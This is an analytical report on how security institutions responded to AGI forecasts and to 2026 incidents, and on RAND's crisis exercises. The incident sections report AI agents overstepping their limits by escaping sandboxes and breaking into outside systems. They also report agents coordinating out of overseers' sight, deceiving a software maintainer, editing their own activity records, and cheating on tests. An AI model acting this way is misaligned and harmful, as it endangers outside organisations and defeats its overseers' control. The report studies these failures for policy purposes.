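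Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that the METR finding is evidence only about the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to systems that match top experts at everything, because AI may lack good data from other fields. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, disagreed in part. He took the report as strong evidence for shorter timelines and moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research.

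Several people said they had changed their minds. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expected it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz asked impatiently why anyone had needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. What METR said may have been stronger evidence, because the companies would probably have said much the same if progress had been slower, whereas METR might not have.

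Insiders' warnings also multiplied. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, who had written *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt, said that "superintelligence is arriving". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, gave a one-in-three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it acted. But the number of warnings is a poor measure of the evidence, because many of the insiders know one another and were reacting to the same report. Christiano, for example, is married to Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who issued another widely quoted warning, according to Mother Jones.

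Lifland is a forecaster, Patel a podcaster and Christiano an AI researcher. Security specialists were mostly an audience for the November debate. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* is an episode of a foreign-policy podcast hosted by Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer, who ran President Biden's National Security Council. They invited Patel to discuss what his forecast would mean for national security and for an agreement with China, which shows that they thought the forecast worth discussing but not that they believed it. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 to Defense One's military readers. The headline attributes it to "experts", who could be AI researchers rather than security analysts, so the article is not evidence that any security analyst had changed their mind.

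RAND's strategists had already chosen to plan for different outcomes rather than decide whom to believe. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 473* that their strategy for the transition to superintelligence is to spend money now to keep American options open, because so much about the next phase is unknown.

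## Agents, cyber operations and the risk of losing control

Security analysts could often find out whether an AI agent had broken into a computer network, whereas they could not check a company's forecast of AGI. A chatbot can advise a hacker on what to do next, while an agent can do it, look at the result and try something else. Agents might therefore replace people as well as assist them, as Jackson notes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026).

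Cyber operations already had their own measures and doctrine, and analysts were used to asking how much skill an attack needs, how long it takes, how far the attackers get and whether attack or defence has the advantage. Mitre used these terms in his March 2025 testimony to the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. He thought such a model could significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defence.

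In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that publicly known cyberattacks have mostly had tactical uses and have fallen short of strategists' expectations, mainly because human experts are scarce. AI is likely to ease that shortage. A state with 200 expert hackers has to choose its targets, but if it could run the same skills as software, its computing power or willingness to take risks would limit it before a lack of experts did.

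Much of this thinking came before the incidents of 2026. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) told policymakers to prepare for AI that plans and carries out cyberattacks, although nobody knew when it would arrive or exactly what it could do. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude in their operations.

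### How far agents can get on their own

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how much an agent can do unaided. On the set of tasks METR adopted in January 2026, GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR then estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered unusually good at finding software flaws.

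These figures are less exact than they look. METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, then at more than three and a half after changing the tasks. In March 2026 a correction to its method cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR also warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. Estimates of the growth rate also differ, with the January data showing the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024 and later estimates putting the doubling time at about four months. Over a year, the faster rate multiplies the horizon by 17 and the slower one by 8.

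The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a test closer to security analysts' concerns. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% completion rate would require about 96% reliability on each step. At a 30% success rate per attempt, an attacker who could make ten attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

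But ten attempts are too few to pin down the success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A real network may also have defenders who notice the first attempt and shut the attacker out before the second.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. No human had directed them to. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models several days later. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack only after the FBI had heard about it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

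The direct damage was small. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* cites Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. Most attempts failed, but they gained administrative access to internal systems. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, apparently related to the tests, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models or software it distributes.

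Reports published in late August made the episode look more serious. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) adds that the agents passed their work to two later generations of agents, which operated undetected for weeks. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how OpenAI scored the test, whereas early accounts had assumed they were after the answers.

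On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained access to the systems of three real organisations, in six of the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In one case, the model reasoned that its plan would be a real attack and "not okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. In another incident that year, an AI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

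On 4 August, AISI reported an incident of its own. A Mythos 5 agent researched the maintainers of a real software project, invented online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve malicious code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity when challenged and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. The magazine counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs, while the Institute for Security and Technology counts 17 actions.

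Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that people were lumping together failures of different kinds.

| Tester | How the agents reached the internet | What they did there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Found a way out of an isolated environment | Broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | A mistake in the setup left them connected | Entered three organisations' systems |
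| Meta | A testing error connected the model | Exploited a weakness at another company |
| AISI | The testers gave them access on purpose | Tried to deceive a real person, among other unsanctioned actions |

Martin thought that nobody was monitoring the agents properly in any of the cases. He added, "You just don't test without monitoring."

### How analysts read them

CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), by Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan, was one of the fullest early responses from a security think tank. It called the breach a shift "from theory to reality" because the incident showed that advanced AI could take harmful actions in the world against its operators' intentions. It also argued that the breach was part of a pattern. METR had found that leading models cheated in at least one in six of their successes on its hardest tasks, and AISI had found that every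 leading model it tested cheated or tried to.

Others reached similar conclusions. Toner (2026), in Fortune, called the attack a turning point. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, called it a "clear warning shot" and distinguished it from two earlier cases involving Claude. In one, Claude carried out most of an operation by itself, but people directed and oversaw it. In the other, Claude escaped from a test environment because a simulated user told it to, and it did not go on to attack anyone.

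Hawkish analysts also became concerned. *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), published in The National Interest by a writer at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, complained that barely anyone had treated the break-in as a scandal and argued for stronger federal oversight.

Many of these institutions had taken loss of control seriously beforehand, so their reactions are weak evidence that they changed their minds. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed ways for governments to prepare for such incidents. In one of RAND's crisis exercises, players learned a week into the game that a cyberattack came from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, "without known motives", as RAND put it. The Institute for Security and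 Technology had run its own exercises that spring and summer. Ten days before Hugging Face's announcement, Carnegie Europe published *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), which described autonomous agents as increasingly common in cyberspace and called for the European Union to monitor them in real time.

Vinh Nguyen, the senior fellow for AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent decades in the national-security establishment and was not surprised either. He told Hendrix (2026) in the interview *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that people in the field had anticipated such an attack, though he had expected it to come from criminals.

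Nguyen did describe other people changing their minds. He said many cybersecurity specialists dismissed Anthropic's announcement of what Mythos could do as hype or marketing, then hurried to check and found that it was real. His account is second-hand and names nobody, and it concerns the ability to find software flaws, which is far short of AGI. But it shows skeptics changing their minds after testing a capability themselves, which they could not do with a chief executive's forecast. A survey of security practitioners closed just before Hugging Face announced the breach, so it could not capture their reaction.

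CNAS's publications show how hard it is to trace a change of view within one institution. In 2024 its researchers Drexel and Withers called existential risks more speculative and further off than catastrophic ones. In December 2025 a CNAS commentary, The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argued that nobody knew whether AGI was possible or whether humans could control it, and that governments should take precautions anyway. Seven months later, Scanlon and Egan wrote that the danger had become real. The tone clearly hardens, but the pieces have different authors and address different dangers. Drexel and Withers were writing about the end of civilisation, while Scanlon and Egan were writing about agents that break into a company, so an analyst could agree with both.

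### A badly built test or a badly behaved model

*The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026), a Lawfare article by a law professor and Brookings fellow, disputed the popular account. Klonick argued that OpenAI had turned off safeguards, built its test environment badly and exposed another company to harm, then described all this as proof of how capable its models were. She did not think OpenAI had staged the attack. She borrowed the term "criti-hype" for warnings that also serve as advertising. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

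Several security professionals agreed with her. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) called it reassuring that the models were trying to pass a test, a goal their owners had set. Mitchell made the same point about the AISI case when she told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

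This reading explains a good deal. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same three conditions in the cases it studied: disabled safeguards, no live monitoring and some route to the internet. A competent test operator controls all three. None of the agents seems to have had an aim beyond its task, and their weights stayed where their owners had put them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) describes the OpenAI agents as having "gone rogue" but notes that they continued to run on OpenAI's computers.

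Mitchell's argument explains less well why the agents did things their tasks did not require. In some of AISI's runs, agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. After OpenAI deleted an unauthorised message board that its agents had set up, they built another by a different method and resumed collaborating. A harder case for the argument is an OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to an internal chat service. It spent about an hour finding a way out of its environment so that it could post them publicly, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, and nobody seems to have asked it to hack anything.

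Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. He told Scientific American that developers have multibillion-dollar incentives to stop this behaviour and "still can't do it". He also said that the science was too immature to show whether it was inevitable. The behaviour has appeared in several companies' models, so one company's training methods probably don't explain it.

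The two explanations are compatible. Either a sealed test environment or agents that respected the limits of their task would have prevented the escape. Which failure matters more depends on what happens outside the laboratory. A company cannot disconnect an agent from the internet, as it can during a test, when customers are paying for that agent to book travel or manage a network. Better test environments will therefore protect the public only while the dangerous models stay inside them.

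Klonick conceded that the safety community could plausibly claim vindication, since enthusiasts had routinely dismissed this scenario as speculative. She and CNAS still disagree, but less than the rhetoric suggests. Both want mandatory incident reporting and more outside scrutiny of models that companies use internally. CNAS also wants much more research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and more money for the government's main testing centre, which has about $10 million a year compared with $88 million for AISI. Klonick prefers liability and security standards, which she says make sense even to people who do not expect models to go rogue. She opposes a "kill switch" law that two members of Congress proposed the day after OpenAI's disclosure, because it targets the machine's power rather than the company's carelessness. Existing law covers little of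 this, and AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* points out that the incident would not have triggered a report under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York.

Another response was to treat such failures as inevitable and useful. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) compares the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that got out of control and disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, called the Hugging Face attack the most consequential hack since the Morris worm. The worm led to the first computer emergency response team, which began with four part-time staff, but a working international network took more than 15 years to build. The article favors building that kind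 of capacity for AI agents over banning risky experiments, but says governments probably do not have 15 years this time. The comparison is imperfect because an AI agent, unlike a worm, can find a new route when someone blocks the old one.

### Loss of control without extinction

RAND had studied the most extreme danger, human extinction, a year before these incidents. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician on *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether one would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction,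 because survivors might rebuild.

The team examined three pathways.

- **Nuclear war.** The team did not think an AI could kill everyone this way, even with all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too widely spread, and the explosions would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Pandemics.** The team judged this a plausible threat, but a difficult one to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would also have to reach the communities that cut themselves off.
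- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would not be enough, because people could move as far as the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to arrange their production on an industrial scale without international monitors noticing.

An AI would also need four capabilities: adopting extinction as an objective, gaining control of the physical systems involved, persuading people to help it and hiding what it was doing, and continuing to operate after the society that maintained it had collapsed. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of them would fail. It found that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. Its initial hypothesis did not fully hold, however, because it still found extinction conceivable, since someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

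The incidents of 2026 fall far short of that list. None of the agents is known to have aimed at extinction or anything like it. They got into computer systems but are not reported to have taken over weapons or factories. One tried to deceive a person into helping it, but the person refused. All of them depended on data centres that people own and run. The incidents are good evidence that agents can exceed their instructions and escape notice, but they provide very little evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction. Even the Institute for Security and Technology, which titled its analysis as a prediction come true, placed the incidents at level 2 on a scale that runs up to 5.

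Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study separates the two dangers too sharply. Once an AI controlled a society, it could order some people to kill others or to build weapons under a false pretext, as governments have done in past genocides. It would also not need to hurry, because humanity would probably never regain control. Vermeer's points about isolated communities and scattered survivors hold only if somebody is still free to resist.

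This is a fair criticism of the three pathways, which all describe attacks on a world that humans still run. But it moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, since the AI must first gain lasting power over whole societies. The critics and the RAND team might then agree that the first priority is to prevent a large and permanent loss of control. Vermeer supports AI safety research because it also reduces lesser, more certain harms. He would not halt AI development to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would prefer to cut nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and watch more closely for pandemics, all of which would help whether or not AI was involved.

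### Danzig's case for acting before AGI

Richard Danzig wanted the Pentagon to act on AI at once, even though he did not believe in AGI. He was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton and sits on RAND's board. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (Danzig, 2025), he warned officials that they urgently needed to prepare for AI's effects on cybersecurity. He explained his reasoning in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack.

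AI can automate both repairing software and attacking it. Experts disagree about which side will benefit more in the long run, but Danzig thought the immediate policy was the same either way. Whoever gets the new tools first can fix their own systems before anyone attacks them, or plant weaknesses in an opponent's systems as a deterrent. He called this advantage significant but "perishable", so delay is harmful even for a country that will eventually catch up.

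He was skeptical of AGI and superintelligence as concepts. He said AI was "spiky", advancing quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, and would not arrive like a messiah and sweep everything else away. He also thought the idea did practical harm, because officials could excuse inaction by saying that AGI would soon change everything. Some officers had used similar reasoning in the 1990s, when he was a senior Navy official. They resisted vaccinating troops against anthrax because they hoped for a single vaccine against every biological threat, and a Nobel laureate had to tell them this was a fantasy.

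Danzig thought the Pentagon already knew about AI but needed "to get out of bed" and act. He partly blamed its structure. The Army, Navy and Air Force each argue for their own kind of warfare when budgets and promotions are at stake, but no equivalent service argues for cyber. He wanted more expertise among senior officials and closer relations with the AI companies, both of which would also be useful if AGI arrived.

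His co-host for the episode, Teddy Collins, had helped write President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, and had seen the opposite problem more often. Officials would agree that AI was a very big deal, then say it might speed up one process by 30% over the next 18 months. Collins wanted them to think much more broadly about how far the changes could go. Danzig accepted this as part of the same failure, but their advice could still conflict when an office had time only to fix today's software or to plan for systems that do not exist yet. Danzig would choose to fix the software.

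The attack on Hugging Face showed on a small scale the unreadiness he had in mind. When the company's staff tried to investigate with American models, the safeguards blocked them because the models could not distinguish a defender examining an attack from someone planning one. The staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead. They could do this because Hugging Face had the equipment and staff to run such a model itself, which a hospital or water company facing the same agents probably would not have.

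## New AGI programmes at RAND and other institutes

RAND began its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023, nine months before OpenAI released o1 and 13 months before DeepSeek released R1, so neither model can have caused it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already in use when it began, and O'Shaughnessy had complained three months earlier that politicians were taking superintelligence too seriously. Later events may still have helped the programme grow. It launched its public newsletter and published its first reports on crisis exercises in 2025. By October 2025 it had become the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. Its director, Joel Predd, is an electrical engineer by training.

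In the newsletter's first post, Mitre and Predd explained that RAND had started the work because AGI was "a technically credible possibility" and assuming otherwise risked leaving the United States "intellectually bankrupt" when it arrived. This argument for conditional planning suits a research programme well because research costs less than most policies.

### The five hard problems

Mitre and Predd set out the initiative's basic framework in a February 2025 paper, dividing the effects of AGI on national security into five problems. Mitre summarised the framework for the Senate a month later.

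1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon. Mitre's example was a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace.
2. Systemic shifts: AGI might change the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it. It could tip old military contests, such as those between hiding and finding, or between precise weapons and large numbers of them.
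3. Empowered non-experts: AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes an untrained person through the steps of making a weapon of mass destruction or dangerous malware. Mitre added that knowing how to build a weapon is not the same as building it, though advances in other fields are making that easier too.
4. Artificial entities: AGI might act in the world independently of the people who made it, and in the extreme case resist being turned off.
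5. Instability: the race to build AGI might itself cause a war.

The fifth problem could arise even if AGI is impossible. Mitre told the senators that what governments believe about AGI could matter as much as the technology itself. If Chinese leaders think an American company is about to give Washington a decisive weapon, they may act on that belief even if it is wrong. Analysts who think AGI is impossible therefore still have a reason to study how others might act on the belief that it is coming.

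In a RAND interview, Mitre gave two examples of how solving one problem can make another worse. A Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense to someone who mainly wants the United States to stay ahead, but it might push China into a race and increase instability. A moratorium until researchers can control AGI would address the danger of a rogue system, but China or another country might use the pause to get ahead and perhaps build a weapon. He advised against designing a strategy around any single problem.

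Mitre's own recommendations were modest. In a video accompanying his testimony, he said the government should learn what the technology can currently do, experiment with it for national security and plan for emergencies. All three would be useful even if AI stopped improving. But the second carries a risk, because Mitre included the search for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". If the Chinese government learned of such a search, it could well conclude that the race described in the fifth problem had started.

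The framework also does not give the likelihood of any of the five problems, or how much of one is worth accepting to reduce another, so two officials could agree with all of it and still want opposite policies.

### How a "Day After AGI" exercise works

Predd and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to crises, rather than through laws and policies written in advance. They therefore rehearse such crises, using a method adapted from RAND's older "Day After" exercises.

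Each exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Usually, 10 to 16 players play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis. They ask questions, discuss options from their imaginary staffs and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process. They then review their first decisions. In some runs, they also work backwards from the crisis to identify what the government could have done to prevent it.

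Notetakers record the discussion. Once RAND has run a scenario several times with different players, its analysts compare the notes. They look for the questions that players' decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the plans they wished someone had already written. The results go into an after-action report.

The first of these reports covered six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Predd and colleagues told the players that, according to American intelligence, the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for direct support.

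The players' advice depended heavily on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted the government to respond aggressively and bypass its normal procedures to move faster. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims for itself, because both halves of the crisis began with a claim nobody in the room could verify.

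RAND has published reports on several other scenarios. The Viral Uplift report draws on 119 participants, and the Societal Warfare report covers games played between June 2025 and April 2026 by former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers.

| Scenario | Runs | Crisis | A main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a crash programme, then an American company claims to have AGI | Advice depended on whether players expected a lasting first-mover advantage |
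| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and AI agents turn out to be responsible | Players needed to know who was responsible before choosing a response |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic | Players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits American anger about AI and jobs, then attacks AI infrastructure | Existing diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough |

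These 27 runs are a small part of the total number of simulations, which RAND now puts in the hundreds. By October 2025, according to Rich Girven of RAND, his team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player-hours. That averages 13 or 14 players per two-hour session.

Robot Insurgency produced the clearest dilemma. In the first turn, the players did not know who had launched the cyberattack. They considered it an act of war if China was responsible and wanted to move forces quickly to prevent an attack on Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to stop it spreading. Predd and colleagues report that the players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. Players in all four runs wanted a private channel to Beijing for such an emergency.

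Two real events in 2026 resembled parts of the exercise. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before it knew who was responsible, and in September the Trump administration announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Neither is strong evidence that the exercise predicted or influenced anything, because investigators often struggle to identify the source of a cyberattack and diplomats have set up crisis channels between rivals since the Cold War.

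RAND's other kind of game covers relations between states throughout the transition to AGI. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how national leaders might develop AGI and bring it into their societies while coping with economic, military and cultural pressures. Players can explore the choices that lead to a crisis, which they cannot do in a Day After exercise because it starts after the crisis has happened. However, Tsunami's designers still had to decide in advance what AGI would do for a country that had it.

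### What the games cannot prove

These games assume the crisis in their scenarios, so they are not evidence that AGI is coming. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Playing Two Moonshots, for example, cannot show whether China will start such a programme.

The games are also poor evidence of what officials would do. Predd and colleagues report that current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs of Robot Insurgency. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere, including 15 junior analysts, filled the other 33. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts. RAND also chose many of the players because they worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so their views cannot be taken to represent those of the wider security community.

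The players also did not have to pay for what they asked for. The exercise is designed to find out what capabilities they wish they had, and people under pressure in an imaginary crisis are likely to wish for a lot. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted secure communications, backup systems for finance, food and health care, faster analysis of AI models and a way to counterattack. A real government would have to weigh these against each other and against everything else in its budget.

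Predd and colleagues deliberately built Robot Insurgency around loss of control because the possible harm was so large, even though they considered it unclear how such a loss would happen. That players discussed loss of control was therefore to be expected. The designers also made small changes to the game between runs. Under the published method, researchers record what players say during the game but do not survey their views before and after it, so the results cannot show whether anyone was more worried about AGI afterwards.

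The games are better at exposing missing plans. When former deputy secretaries cannot work out how the government would shut down only the most dangerous machines, or which infrastructure to disconnect first, they have found a gap that would matter just as much if the attacker were human.

### Comparable work elsewhere

Reasoning models and R1 came too late to influence RAND's original decision to work on AGI, but they could have influenced other institutes, which took up the subject mainly in 2025 and 2026. Much of the new work has been collaborative, such as Perry World House's volume on the AGI race, a joint project with RAND. RAND Europe wrote the 2025 proposals for handling loss-of-control emergencies. CSIS and CFR have addressed AGI within wider work on AI, such as CSIS's analysis of DeepSeek and export controls and the work of CFR's Vinh Nguyen.

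The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) focused more on winning than on hedging. In a January memo, SCSP (2025) counted at least two Chinese national programmes that openly aimed at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It contrasted them with the United States, which had no national programme with AGI in its name. A Chinese institute devoted to AGI is no better evidence of the Chinese government's beliefs than RAND's center is of the US government's, so the memo does not necessarily contradict Chan's later testimony that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

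In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) worked directly with the government. On 26 March 2025, the day after Mitre's testimony, it held a workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five futures for 2030 that the group considered:

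- AI stalls at roughly its current level.
- AI becomes much more capable but falls short of AGI, and society becomes dangerously dependent on it.
- Two or more powers have superintelligence that they can control.
- One power has superintelligence that it can control.
- Nobody can control superintelligence.

Three of the five futures involve superintelligence, and none of the five stops at AGI. The organisers chose them to highlight neglected dangers, so the proportions don't indicate how likely each outcome is. Their main conclusion was that governments should prepare for the whole range, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

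Cass-Beggs and da Mota also list a much stronger recommendation from the workshop, to prevent anyone in the world from developing AGI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. Such a ban would need far more support than the possibility of AGI. The recommendation shows how easily a discussion of what to do if AGI arrives can lead to a policy that makes sense only to people who already think AGI fairly likely. The organisers note that the report does not necessarily reflect every participant's views.

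In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a meeting on AGI in Washington, where Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu joined experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and other organisations. They discussed what would count as a warning sign of AGI and which "no-regrets" actions (those worth taking whatever happens) the government could take. Scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the federation in 1945, and it still works mainly on catastrophic dangers.

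More than 300 people attended the Federation of American Scientists' wider series of workshops on AI and global risk. The resulting report, *Converging Risks* (2026), sorts opinion about AI into three groups. In the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped, and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and distracted policymakers. In the "normal technology" view, it is powerful but manageable, like electricity. In the "autonomous power" view, it may lead to systems that escape human control. The report relies mostly on the last two, on the grounds that they make questions of global risk easier to see. That is reasonable for a study of risk, but it means the report is not evidence that the "mirage" view has been discredited.

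The federation also suggests that policymakers ask whether evidence about a risk will arrive in time for them to change course. This is a good reply to O'Shaughnessy's advice to focus on other problems until new evidence appeared.

### Government bodies and their names

Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) records a proposal, introduced on 31 July 2025, for a Pentagon "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". House and Senate negotiators' compromise defence bill in December named it the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) explained that the committee's subject still included the military implications of AGI, so the new name did not mean that Congress had lost interest in AGI.

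The bill became law on 18 December 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the Pentagon must set up the committee by 1 April 2026 and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The report will be better evidence than the law of how seriously senior officers take AGI. AGI was also a small part of what Congress wanted from the Pentagon. The act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, who analysed it for a legal institute, note that many aim to speed up AI adoption.

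President Trump named Jay Clayton head of the White House's "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. According to a charter cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the group is to review the risks of AI, examine how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and recommend ways to improve its response under existing law. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will also consult consumers, AI companies and religious organisations, among others.

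None of these tasks depends on whether superintelligence is possible. The name comes from an executive order of 29 September, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* points out that the technology did not change with the terminology, though the order argues that the older term no longer fits the best current systems and calls for a proposed federal definition of the new one. The order has made vocabulary nearly useless as evidence of official opinion, because a federal document about superintelligence may now concern a chatbot that answers tax questions.

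Clayton spoke about competition, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). His group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If that period began with the announcement, it ends on 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's deadline.

### Skeptics in the programmes

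Some RAND staff work on AGI without expecting it. None of the five researchers in RAND's 2024 newsletter had put loss of control first, but two, Edward Geist and Benjamin Boudreaux, have since written for the AGI center. A third, Nidhi Kalra, runs a different center in the same RAND division.

Geist and Boudreaux do not seem to have changed their minds. Both co-wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which aims to turn a polarised argument into work on practical strategies. The paper gives two conditions for benefiting from AI. People must keep meaningful control over their lives as they live alongside it, and rival states must remain stable enough to make that possible. The first condition is close to Boudreaux's earlier worry about the erosion of human agency, which he could bring to a programme on AGI without adopting anyone's forecast.

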